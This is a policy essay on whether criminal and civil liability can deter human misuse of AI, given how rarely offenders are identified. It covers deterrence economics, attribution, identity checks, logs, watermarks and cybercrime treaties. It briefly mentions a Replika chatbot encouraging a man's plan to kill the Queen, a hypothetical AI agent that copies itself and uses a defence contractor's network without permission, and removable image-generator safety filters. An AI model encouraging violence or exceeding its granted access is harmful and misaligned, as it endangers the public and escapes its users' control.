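# Can legal liability deter AI misuse when offenders are rarely identified?

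## What deterrence, liability and attribution mean

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause unlawful harm. Examples include cloning an executive's voice to defraud a company, making sexual images of a former partner, and using a chatbot to help with malware or plan an attack. The term excludes accidents and harm caused by a model's own misbehaviour. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse in nearly the same way, as intentional use for harmful ends, and concede that people will disagree about what counts as harmful. Limiting the term to unlawful harm settles part of that disagreement, because it covers only what the law already forbids.

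Fraud, hacking and threats were crimes long before chatbots, and legislatures have since added offences aimed at sexual deepfakes. It is less clear whether these laws change what people do, because police arrest so few online offenders. One estimate puts the enforcement rate for cybercrime in the United States (arrests divided by reported incidents) at about three per thousand.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and compensation

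Liability means that a court can punish someone for a harm or make them pay for it. It can help in three separate ways, and people arguing about AI misuse often shift from one to another.

Deterrence works by influencing a choice, as when a would-be fraudster thinks about prison and decides not to commit the fraud. In his review *Deterrence*, the Carnegie Mellon criminologist Nagin distinguishes general deterrence, the effect of the threat of punishment, from specific deterrence, the effect of punishment on the person who undergoes it. Despite the name, punishment may not deter that person. Nagin and his co-authors concluded that prison, compared with sanctions outside prison, either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. "Deterrence" with no adjective normally means general deterrence.

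Incapacitation prevents crime by taking away an offender's ability to commit it, even if the offender still wants to. A man in a cell cannot phone his victims. In milder online versions, a company closes an account, or police carry out a takedown, which means seizing or shutting down the servers, sites or accounts that offenders depend on. The offender stays free and may start again elsewhere. Criminologists use the term displacement for offending that moves to another place, tool or method after enforcement. Prison has a similar limit, because other people take the prisoner's place. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites an estimate that locking offenders up lowers the general crime rate by only about six percent, and gives the example of a jailed drug dealer whose corner soon has a new dealer.

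Compensation makes up for a loss the victim has already suffered. It may also deter, if the person who has to pay foresaw having to, but it can repay the victim without deterring the offender. For example, when a bank refunds a customer for a stolen card, the customer recovers the money but the thief loses nothing.

### Criminal and civil liability, and who can be the defendant

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and can seek a prison sentence. It must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and usually it must prove a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act. In a civil case, the injured person, or sometimes a public body, sues for money or a court order, and the standard of proof is lower. Civil liability often rests on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm even if they took reasonable care.

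The three possible defendants in a case of AI misuse are the user who did it, the provider, which is the company through which the user reached the model, and the developer, which is the company that trained the model. The provider and developer are often the same company. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without an account or supervision, may have no provider, and its developer has little control over it after release. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

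The law is straightforward when applied to users, since misuse is intentional by definition, but in practice they are hard to find. In a civil suit, they may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award.

Companies, by contrast, are easy to find and can usually pay, but they rarely have the state of mind that criminal law requires. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, US prosecutors who want to convict someone for helping with another person's crime must generally show that the helper intended the crime to succeed, not just that they knew about it. The guide compares the prosecutions of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, and FedEx. Backpage staff rewrote prostitution adverts to get them past moderation and coached advertisers to do the same. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more.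 FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial. An AI company that sells the same chatbot to everyone looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

Some civil claims face the same obstacle. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit under an antiterrorism statute, the US Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" before a platform could be liable for aiding and abetting. People who want AI companies to pay for misuse therefore tend to favour negligence or strict liability, which do not require proof that the company intended the harm. Holding a third party liable because it could have prevented another person's wrong is an old practice called gatekeeper liability. Anderljung and Hazell point to the US rule that lets cardholders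 dispute unauthorised charges above $50. The rule does not punish the thief, but it gives banks a reason to spend money on security.

### The attribution ladder

Attribution means establishing who is behind an act, which can range from identifying the account used to proving that a named person did it. A case can stop at any of five steps. Someone has to notice the harmful act. Investigators then have to tie it to an account, tie the account to a person, and gather proof that would stand up in court. The person also has to be somewhere a court can reach.

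Lin's Hoover Institution essay, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, uses an invented example to show how attribution can go wrong. A man called George, at a keyboard in Greece, takes over a computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The Arkansas computer belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about the attack.

The defenders must first notice the attack. If nothing visibly breaks, they may never notice it, or may notice only when the traces are old. Next they look up the address the traffic came from and subpoena the internet company for the subscriber's name. By then the company may have deleted its logs, or many customers may have been sharing the address. If the company can identify the subscriber, it will name Karen. Tracing the traffic from her to Greece requires access to her computer, and if she lived in Brazil, the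 investigators might need Brazilian permission.

Even if investigators reach George's account, someone else may have stolen his login. Lin compares this to a hit-and-run, where police may know whose car it was but not who was driving. A biometric trace such as typing rhythm helps only if there is a database to match it with. Investigators usually end up with many weak clues that point the same way, and some of these may be hard to use in court. One of Lin's examples comes from a private Chinese forum that a US intelligence agency has secretly infiltrated. It could convince an analyst, but a prosecutor might never be able to show it to a jury.

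George may also have been working for somebody. In Lin's story, he is a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group whose boss is friendly with a Russian intelligence officer. Lin treats attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible as separate findings, and thinks the last depends heavily on legal and political judgment. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, likewise reject the view that attribution is a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. But Lin stresses that attackers can never be fully sure of staying hidden, and that this doubt makes deterrence possible online.

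The chances of getting past each rung multiply. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities: the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction given arrest, and so on. Suppose a case has an even chance of getting past each of the five rungs. About three in a hundred such cases (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03) would end with a provable case against someone within a court's reach. Perfect record-keeping that made the step from act to account certain would double this to about six in a hundred, but it would not help if the offender lived beyond the reach of any court.

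### What an offence costs the offender

Three terms describe the threat an offender faces. Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction, and one part of it, the certainty of apprehension, is the probability of arrest. Severity is how heavy a sanction is when a court imposes it. The expected sanction is certainty multiplied by severity.

The idea owes its modern form to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when it promises more than other uses of the same time and resources. He writes Y for the gain, p for the probability of conviction and f for the punishment, turned into money. For prison that means the earnings lost plus whatever value the prisoner puts on freedom and ordinary consumption. With U for how much a sum of money is worth to the person, the expected value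 of the offence is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Every offender keeps the gain, Y, but only those convicted pay the sanction, f. If p is the probability of conviction, the offence is worth Y − pf to someone who cares only about the average outcome. It is therefore worthwhile to him whenever Y exceeds pf, leaving aside what he could have earned honestly.

In a hypothetical case, a fraud brings in $10,000, and the fraudster has a 0.3 percent chance of a sanction that would feel like a loss of $500,000. The expected cost is 0.003 × $500,000, or $1,500, which leaves the fraudster $8,500 ahead on average. To make the expected cost exceed the gain, the state could raise the probability of a sanction above 2 percent, nearly seven times its present level. It could also keep the probability the same and impose a sanction that feels like a loss of more than $3.3 million.

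In theory, raising the probability of punishment (p) deters as well as raising its severity (f), and raising severity is cheaper because catching people takes police and courts. Becker concluded that if offenders respond only to the product of p and f, society does best with a tiny probability of an enormous punishment. But real sanctions are limited by what a defendant has, and someone who cannot pay $5 million loses no more from a judgment of that size than from one that takes everything he owns. Research on offenders also generally finds that certainty deters more than severity. Becker's model can account for this only if offenders like risk, so that a remote chance of ruin bothers them less than the product suggests. Nagin's explanation is that a person can lose his job and the good opinion of family and friends from arrest alone, before any sentence.

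The probability in the formula is perceived certainty, the would-be offender's own estimate of the chance of getting caught. It can differ widely from the true figure, and Tyler reports that behaviour follows the perceived one. If the fraudster above believes his risk is 5 percent, the expected cost looks like $25,000 and he does not commit the fraud. If he believes it is zero, the expected cost looks like zero however long the sentence. Tyler gives the example of a publicised crackdown on drunk driving, where offences fell at first but returned to their old level once drivers worked out that the real risk was still low. Apel's review of such research, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, finds that people know the legal penalties imperfectly yet respond to changes in enforcement, most of all for conduct that concerns them personally.

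### Who misuses AI, and how traceable they are

An average probability hides large differences between offenders, and the ladder shows where they come from.

Offenders are easiest to trace when the victim knows them. Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received a 15-year sentence, the first under the federal law against publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent. The case involved both kinds of image and threats of violence. He was accused of cyberstalking former partners, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). Victims in such cases notice quickly and can often name a suspect before anyone examines a computer.

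A domestic fraudster is usually a stranger to the victim, but both are subject to the same courts. David Sanchez, a Florida man, posed as the online streamer N3ON to the organisers of a cryptocurrency project and sent them an AI-made recording of the streamer's voice. They transferred about $260,000. Sanchez used aliases and fake accounts and moved the money in ways meant to hide its source, but he was still sentenced to 47 months in prison in November 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison*, 2026).

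For foreign criminal groups, the last rung is the hard one. Three foreign nationals were indicted in Manhattan, and prosecutors accuse them of using AI to pose as executives and lawyers (Li, 2026, *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*). They were arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom, which do extradite, but the extradition requests were still pending in early November 2026, according to *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post summarising the prosecutors' announcement. The action on record against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, is more limited, with OpenAI banning the group's accounts and blocking new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. A ban requires only the account rung, and it cuts the group off from one tool without naming anyone.

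Finally, some offenders work for states. Lin's example is from 2013, before today's AI tools, when the security firm Mandiant traced years of corporate espionage to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant was highly confident that the unit was responsible and could profile several of the individual hackers, but it was unsure of their real names. A government is unlikely to hand over its own soldiers in any case, so the threat of a trial does little to deter them.

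Convictions like those of Strahler and Sanchez make the news because the cases got through every stage of enforcement. These convictions show that the law can punish AI misuse, but not how often it does, because cases that stall earlier are seldom announced.

### Four views

People who accept all of this still disagree about what liability can do. Some think threatening users with punishment cannot work while so few offenders are identified, however long the sentences. Others think providers can make misuse traceable by keeping logs and running know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity before or during service. A third group would hold AI suppliers liable, since they are easy to find and able to pay. A fourth would rely mainly on safety rules for AI systems and on disrupting offenders' operations, with lawsuits and prosecutions in support.

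## First view: threats against users fail while few are identified

### The argument

Would-be offenders respond to their chance of getting caught. Online that chance is tiny, and courts cannot make up for it by giving heavier sentences to the few people they convict. So new offences for AI misuse, and longer sentences for existing ones, will deter very little.

Writing on AI has supported the premise that offenders are hard to identify since at least 2018, when 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI published a forecast of how people would abuse the technology. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) called the ability to attribute an attack "a necessary (though not sufficient) condition" of deterring and punishing attackers, and attribution itself "a notoriously difficult problem". Even a government that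 identifies the attacker may stay quiet to protect a source, or may not want to punish an act it wants to remain free to commit itself.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, predicted that AI would make attackers harder to identify. A person who leaves the work to software need not be near the victim, and may be more willing to attack if they know nobody will trace it to them. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a German ministry and kills the finance minister. Investigators trace the robot to an office supply shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, and have no further leads.

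Brundage and colleagues still count punishment as a defence, alongside spam filters and better-informed users. To conclude that threats fail because offenders are hard to identify, one also has to show that harsher penalties cannot make up for the low chance of being caught.

Some criminologists have thought it obvious that threats fail when few offenders are identified. Raymond Paternoster wrote in 1987 that if deterrence works, "it does so solely through perceived certainty". Mendes and McDonald quote him and disagree in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*. In their account, a potential criminal multiplies the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction after arrest, and the sentence. A 40 percent chance of arrest, a 50 percent chance of conviction and a ten-year sentence give an expected two years in prison. If any of the three is zero, the expected sentence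 is zero, so arrests that never led to punishment would deter nobody who reasons this way.

*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

Most studies of offenders find that certainty of punishment counts for more than severity. But the pessimistic argument holds even if Tullock is right that longer sentences can make up for a lower chance of punishment, because sentences can only be lengthened so far. A one-in-four chance of a year in prison gives an expected sentence of three months. If the chance were three in a thousand, the sentence would have to be 83 years to give the same expected sentence.

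### Multiplying the penalty

Economists' standard remedy for weak enforcement is to raise the penalty, which should ideally equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If offenders face a 25 percent chance of punishment, they should pay four times the harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle and finds early versions in the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria and in Jeremy Bentham.

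His example is a firm with a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could limit the damage to $5 million by changing its operations. That change is worth $10,000 to society on average (1 percent of the $1 million difference). If victims can make the firm pay only a quarter of the time, the change saves the firm just $2,500, so it won't spend $5,000 on it. If damages are four times as high, the change saves the firm the full $10,000, so it will spend the $5,000.

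Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, write the rule as h/p, where h is the harm and p is the probability of detection. They had already applied the idea to civil suits in *Punitive Damages* (1998), where they argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, meaning money beyond what compensates the victim, only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They also mention a second use, taking away the gain from a malicious act, which suits deliberate wrongdoing better.

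The probability in the formula is the chance of capture the offender faced when he acted. By the time he is in court, that chance is one, and Craswell warns that a judge who used that figure would apply no multiplier.

The table applies the rule to a fraud that moves $10,000 from a victim to an offender, so harm and gain are equal. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the offender would give up $50,000 to avoid a year in prison.

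| Chance of a sanction | Multiplier | Sanction needed | The same in prison time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | $40,000 | about 10 months |
| 5% | 20 | $200,000 | 4 years |
| 1% | 100 | $1 million | 20 years |
| 0.3% | 333 | $3.3 million | 67 years |

Four years in prison for a $10,000 fraud would already be harsh, given that David Sanchez got 47 months for using a cloned voice to take about $260,000. If only 0.3 percent of offenders are identified, making up for the low risk with longer sentences would mean life in prison for the same $10,000 fraud.

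### Where the remedy breaks down

Raising damages cannot make up for a low chance of identification when offenders have few assets, because they can lose only what they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In his model of accidents, people with few enough assets take no care under strict liability, and care increases with wealth. The same logic applies to deliberate harm. Suppose a fraudster has $30,000, including the proceeds of the fraud. If the chance of a judgment against him is 0.3 percent, his expected loss is at most $90. However large the damages, a $10,000 fraud would lose him money on average only if his chance of having to pay were above one in three.

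Legal economists long used "judgment-proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose using "disappearing defendant" for offenders who are not caught and "judgment-proof" for those who are caught but cannot pay. The multiplier addresses the first problem by raising the penalty for those who are caught, which soon makes them judgment-proof. Craswell adds that bigger penalties can even backfire, because they give firms a reason to operate with less capital. A fraudster can similarly move his takings somewhere a court will not find them.

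When fines have taken everything a person owns, the state still has prison. But years in prison do not add up the way dollars do. In their 2008 survey, Polinsky and Shavell think it particularly important that the first years may hurt most, because of the stigma and the brutality of prison life, and that criminals are thought to discount the future heavily. Suppose the fraudster in the table discounts it by 10 percent a year. Then $50,000 a year for ever is worth only $500,000 to him today, and even a life sentence cannot feel like more than that. It would not deter a $10,000 fraud unless his chance of serving it were above 2 percent. If he valued a year of freedom at $100,000, the threshold would drop to 1 percent, still more than three times the estimated enforcement rate. (Someone with a career and a reputation has more to lose, and for that person the threshold is lower.)

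Very heavy sentences also remove the incentive to stop at a lesser crime, which economists call marginal deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, if kidnapping alone carries the maximum sentence, the law gives a kidnapper no reason not to kill his victim. Likewise, if making one fake sexual image carried the same sentence as a year of extortion with fake images, a man who had made one would face no heavier sentence for going on to extortion. The police can restore the incentive by putting more effort into the worse cases, such as kidnappings that end in murder, but that again means raising the certainty of punishment.

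Courts also limit penalties. Craswell notes that jurors, judges and prosecutors sometimes balk at penalties that look too large, in which case raising the penalty lowers the chance that anyone imposes it. In civil cases, the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to the compensatory award would satisfy due process. Punitive damages of nine times the harm, plus compensation for the harm itself, total ten times the harm, which is enough to offset a 10 percent chance of liability. With the same damages and a 0.3 percent chance of liability, a fraudster who did $10,000 of harm would face expected damages of $300.

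McMichael and Viscusi (2022) find that the Court's decisions also require that defendants have fair notice of how large a penalty they risk. A multiplier based on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of several would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. None of these limits applies to prison sentences, but a prosecutor asking for 67 years would meet resistance from jurors.

Higher penalties also make mistakes more harmful. Polinsky and Shavell show that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, just as letting guilty people go does, because it narrows the gap between the penalties that offenders and law-abiding people can expect. Online, the innocent person may be someone like Karen, the 84-year-old whose hijacked computer appears to be the attacker. Multiplying the penalty by 333 would also multiply the penalty she would face if she were wrongly blamed.

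Craswell thinks the multiplier is rarely necessary. Enforcement usually gets more likely as conduct gets worse, so a firm that behaves better lowers both its chance of being penalized and the size of the penalty, and modest penalties can then deter as well as large ones. This probably applies to AI fraud to some extent, since a theft of millions attracts investigators who would not pursue a theft of $500. But a fraudster can respond by taking $500 from each of many people. Where penalties can't go any higher, Craswell suggests raising the chance of punishment instead. If a violation does $5 million of harm and the most a court can collect is $10 million, raising that chance from 25 to 50 percent restores full deterrence. Governments usually settle for less because enforcement costs money.

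### What new offences would change

A new offence can still help if it makes cases easier to win. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people through gig-work sites to carry out parts of a crime. In one scenario, the user behind the agent is anonymous and his intent is unknown. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risks are common knowledge, and an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails.

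Strict liability would spare prosecutors from proving the user's state of mind, but they would still have to find the user. It would not make it more likely that an act is noticed or that the person responsible is identified and brought to court.

The guardrail offence is more promising. It would punish a dangerous act before any harm followed, as environmental law can punish a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank before they spill. Polinsky and Shavell point out that such sanctions can deter even if they are smaller, because the expected harm from a risky act is less than the harm when things go wrong. Smaller sanctions are also less likely to exceed what a defendant owns. A provider may also hold a record of the attempt. But the offence would cover many people who were only curious, and it would have little effect on someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes the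 safeguards.

### The case for punishing users

Defenders of user liability can accept the arithmetic but dispute the figure it uses, three in a thousand. That figure is an average, and some offenders are much more likely to be identified than others.

Some offenders are known to their victims, as James Strahler was to his former partners. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when victims know who hurt them, private suits can provide much of the enforcement, because victims have both the evidence and a reason to use it. When victims don't know, society needs police. A man who makes fake nudes of an ex-girlfriend might have a chance of facing consequences closer to one in four than to three in a thousand, and at one in four the penalty required in the table is one that courts routinely impose.

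Others are amateurs. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would give unskilled people abilities that used to require experts. Somebody who needs a chatbot to write malware may be just as unskilled at hiding, and may well be using their own account and bank card. In that case AI would increase both the number of offenders and the share of them that police could trace. They also predicted that AI will make attacks harder to attribute, which would lower that share, but this is more plausible for people who already know what they are doing.

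Repeat offenders risk being caught each time they commit a crime, so a small chance per offence can become a substantial one over a career. One arrest can also expose an offender's other crimes. Craswell compares this to inspectors who find one leaking truck and then check the haulage firm's whole fleet, and says that investigations of tax fraud and drug rings sometimes work the same way.

Another defence of legal liability does not depend on catching offenders. Just Security describes criminal law as dealing with conduct that society regards as morally blameworthy, and legislators tell people which conduct that is by passing a law. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* lists shame, embarrassment and stigma among the consequences of crime that courts do not impose. Private shame does not depend on detection, so it has a probability of one in Becker's formula. To someone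 who cares only about average losses, guilt that feels like losing $1,000 weighs about as much as a 0.3 percent chance of losing $333,000.

This works only on people who know the law and care about it, and only if they learn something new from it. A teenager who thinks a fake nude of a classmate is a joke may reconsider after learning that it is a crime. A professional fraudster already knows that fraud is a crime, and an extra penalty for using AI will not make him ashamed of committing fraud. The argument therefore supports offences for conduct that some people do not yet see as wrong, especially sexual deepfakes, but offers little support for longer sentences when a familiar crime involves AI.

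Punishment can also stop someone whom the threat of it would not have deterred. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told a chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot's replies encouraged him. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle after he climbed in with a crossbow. Chail used the chatbot more as a confidant than as a tool, and he probably gave little thought to his odds of arrest. Custody still protected the public. Police could detain him because he came in person, which a fraudster working from another continent never has to do.

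### Which offenders fit which account

Pessimists about deterrence are right about organised fraud from abroad, professional hacking and work for hostile states. The people doing these things already know they are illegal, and their risk of being caught is so low that no prison sentence would be long enough to deter them. The pessimists are also right about careful, anonymous people using open-weight models.

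This view is wrong about much of the misuse that happens between people who know each other, such as sexual deepfakes of classmates and former partners, harassment, and threats. The victim can often name the offender, who usually lives under the same courts and may have a job or a place at school to lose. If police ignore such complaints, the chance of punishment is still low, but police can change that by giving the complaints higher priority.

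Liability's effect on fraud against strangers in the same country is harder to judge. Sanchez tried hard to hide and still went to prison. Whether his sentence deters others depends on whether they think investigators could catch them too.

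## Second view: misuse can be made traceable

Investigators' chances of catching someone like Sanchez depend partly on choices by governments and companies. Legislators can require AI companies to check who their customers are, companies can keep records for longer, and countries can answer each other's requests for evidence in days instead of months. People who hold this view accept the arithmetic about sentences but deny that the probability of being caught is fixed. They think that if governments raise it far enough, sentences of ordinary length will deter misuse.

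Officials have long said this about hacking. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US Defense Secretary, warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them. In its 2015 cyber strategy, the Defense Department wrote that spending on intelligence had reduced attackers' anonymity (quoted in Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, 2020).

### A chain of probabilities

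Suppose that victims, banks or AI companies notice half of all frauds of a certain kind. Investigators tie a fifth of those to a named person, three in ten of the people they name are within a court's reach, and courts convict three in ten of those. The chance that any one fraud ends in a conviction is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009

or 0.9 percent. The figures are hypothetical, but they show why small gains matter: doubling any one of them doubles the total, to 1.8 percent.

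Some links have more room to improve than others. If somebody noticed every fraud, the overall chance of conviction would be 1.8 percent, whereas tying every noticed fraud to a person would raise it to 4.5 percent. Modest gains along the whole chain do nearly as well. With 0.6 for noticing and 0.4 for each of the other links, the chance is 3.8 percent. At the same $50,000 price for a year in prison, the sentence for a $10,000 fraud under the multiplier rule then falls from 22 years to about five. That is still harsh, but over fifty such frauds the chance of at least one conviction would rise from 36 to 86 percent.

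Simple multiplication can overstate a gain because the links affect each other. Suppose a new hotline brings in every fraud that victims used to leave unreported, but most of these are small cases with few clues. If investigators can solve only 5 percent of the new cases, the total rises to 1.1 percent instead of 1.8 percent. Offenders also have to hear about an improvement before it can deter them.

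### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer check helps link an act to a person. It gives an AI provider an identity document from the start, so investigators who trace a cloned voice to an account can get a name with one legal demand. Otherwise, the provider may hold only an email address, a network address and a card number, all of which could belong to someone else.

US banks must already be able to form a reasonable belief about each customer's true identity, under a federal rule cited in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). AI companies that check identities have mostly done so by choice. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to some of its most advanced models through its interface for software developers. Criminals could also run their own models on rented computing power,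 and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Criminals can get past identity checks by buying stolen documents, paying a stranger to pass the check, or taking over an account that has already passed it. They can also sign up as a company. Arbel and colleagues point out that Delaware lets people form a limited liability company without naming its owners, and that the US Treasury has exempted American companies from a federal duty to report their owners. Criminals can also avoid providers by downloading an open-weight model. Identity checks will therefore catch mainly people who would not go to this trouble, such as a student making fake nudes of a classmate or a first-time fraudster using his own card.

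### Keeping the records

A verified name does not help much unless the company also keeps logs of what the account did. Logs can record when someone used a model, from which network address, what they typed and what the model returned. Investigators with a fake image can then search the logs for the session that produced it.

How long a company keeps its logs matters because victims are often slow to complain. If, for example, 40 percent of complaints arrive within 30 days and 80 percent within six months, keeping logs for six months instead of 30 days doubles the share of cases in which the company still has the evidence.

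AI companies largely decide for themselves how long to keep user logs. US police can order a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or court order, but this doesn't recover data the company has already deleted. A law requiring providers to keep everything would face legal obstacles in the EU. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep data on all their customers' communications for six months to two years, ruling that it went further than was strictly necessary to fight serious crime. Companies could instead keep ordinary logs briefly and those of suspicious accounts for longer, though an offender could still hide his network address or open a new account for each job.

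### Tying AI agents to people

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to trace an act to a person. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because somewhere in the process an agent used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. In a malicious version, one person has set all this up to build a network of hijacked computers.

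They call the task of connecting each agent's actions to a human "thin" identity, and to solve it they propose the "algorithmic corporation", a new kind of company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. A public registry would list the company's owners and its public key, a code for checking digital signatures. The company's managing agent would hold the matching private key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check an agent's signature before dealing with it. After a crime, investigators could trace the signature from the agent to the company and then to its owner. Web browsers already check websites' certificates in much the same way.

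Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt this voluntarily. Someone in a deepfake never chose to deal with the agent that made it, and a seller of illegal goods does not want to know who is buying. They would therefore make registration compulsory for agents acting in public and require businesses to check it, perhaps by making businesses that skip the check share liability for the harm. This remains an academic proposal.

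Registering AI agents to their owners would work best where money changes hands. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks, which relies on cryptocurrency and discloses little about how it operates. If the site had to check agents' credentials, police could find out who was behind a suspicious job. Scam emails and phone calls that use cloned voices usually don't go through a check like this. A criminal could also pay someone else to register as the owner, much as criminals use front men for ordinary companies.

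### Marks on generated media

A provenance mark shows where a piece of media came from. It can be signed information stored with the file or a watermark, which is a pattern in the image or sound that people do not notice but software can detect. If the fake recording that Sanchez sent had carried a mark, investigators could have identified the tool that made it and asked the company which account was responsible. Marks can also help platforms notice fakes.

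Most marks identify a tool, so investigators still need the company's logs and a real name. Suppose the mark survives in half of cases, the company still has its logs in 60 percent of those, and the account details are genuine in half of the cases with logs. This route would then identify 15 percent of offenders (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). If other methods already identify 20 percent and the two work independently, together they identify 32 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.85). That would raise the probability for the whole chain from 0.9 to 1.4 percent.

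Unlike most of these measures, marking is now legally required in several places. The EU's AI Act, its 2024 law on AI systems, requires providers to make AI-generated audio, images, video and text detectable by software, and California and China have adopted similar rules. A careful offender can take a screenshot, which drops the signed information, distort the file until the watermark can't be detected, or use a tool that adds no mark. Someone can also copy a mark onto another file and send investigators to the wrong company or customer.

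### Sharing information and hiring investigators

A fraudster banned by one company can open an account with its competitor the same day. If the companies share his phone numbers, payment details and methods, the competitor may recognise him, and investigators can connect what looked like separate small frauds. US law already protects banks that share suspicions of money laundering with one another under certain conditions. Leading AI companies voluntarily share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But one company's mistake could spread to all of them, so that a person whose account a criminal has stolen loses access everywhere. Requiring companies to report users to the police would go further than sharing information with one another.

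More cyber investigators would help identify offenders and prove cases against them. Suppose a specialist costs $200,000 a year and completes ten cases. Each case costs $20,000, twice the loss from a $10,000 fraud, so the spending makes sense only if an arrest stops or deters other frauds. It often will when the offender has hundreds of victims. When a fraudster commits small thefts in many places, police can pool the complaints nationally so that the combined case looks worth pursuing. Hiring investigators requires a budget but no new legal powers, and lawful users would not have to give up any information.

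### Evidence from other countries

Legal reach across borders is the hardest part of enforcement to strengthen because it depends on other governments. According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, evidence may be in several countries or in an unidentified one, while police powers end at the national border.

The main treaty in force is the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2001. Its members agree to criminalise acts such as illegal access and computer-related fraud, and to help each other investigate. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The treaty's Second Additional Protocol would speed up investigations by letting investigators ask a service provider in another country directly for a subscriber's details, as Digital Watch's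 *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence* explains. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. Costa Rica's, in 2026, was the fourth, according to CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

The EU has gone further among its own members with a 2023 regulation that applies from August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

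The UN adopted a broader Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories but three ratifications by early December 2026, a little over a year after signing opened. At that rate, reaching 40 would take more than a decade, though the pace may pick up as national parliaments finish their work. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has not signed. Cambodia, the base of a scam operation whose accounts OpenAI banned, has signed but not ratified.

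The three that have ratified are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the entry *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images shared without consent, so it could ratify the treaty without taking on a duty to help investigate a sexual deepfake. Vietnam will use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. Police may be able to identify an offender if they get evidence faster, but they still need his government to hand him over or prosecute him.

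| Measure | Main link it strengthens | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for AI accounts | Tying the act to a person | Mostly company practice |
| Identity checks for rented computing power | Tying the act to a person | Proposed US rule (2024) |
| Longer log retention | Tying the act to a person | Mostly company practice |
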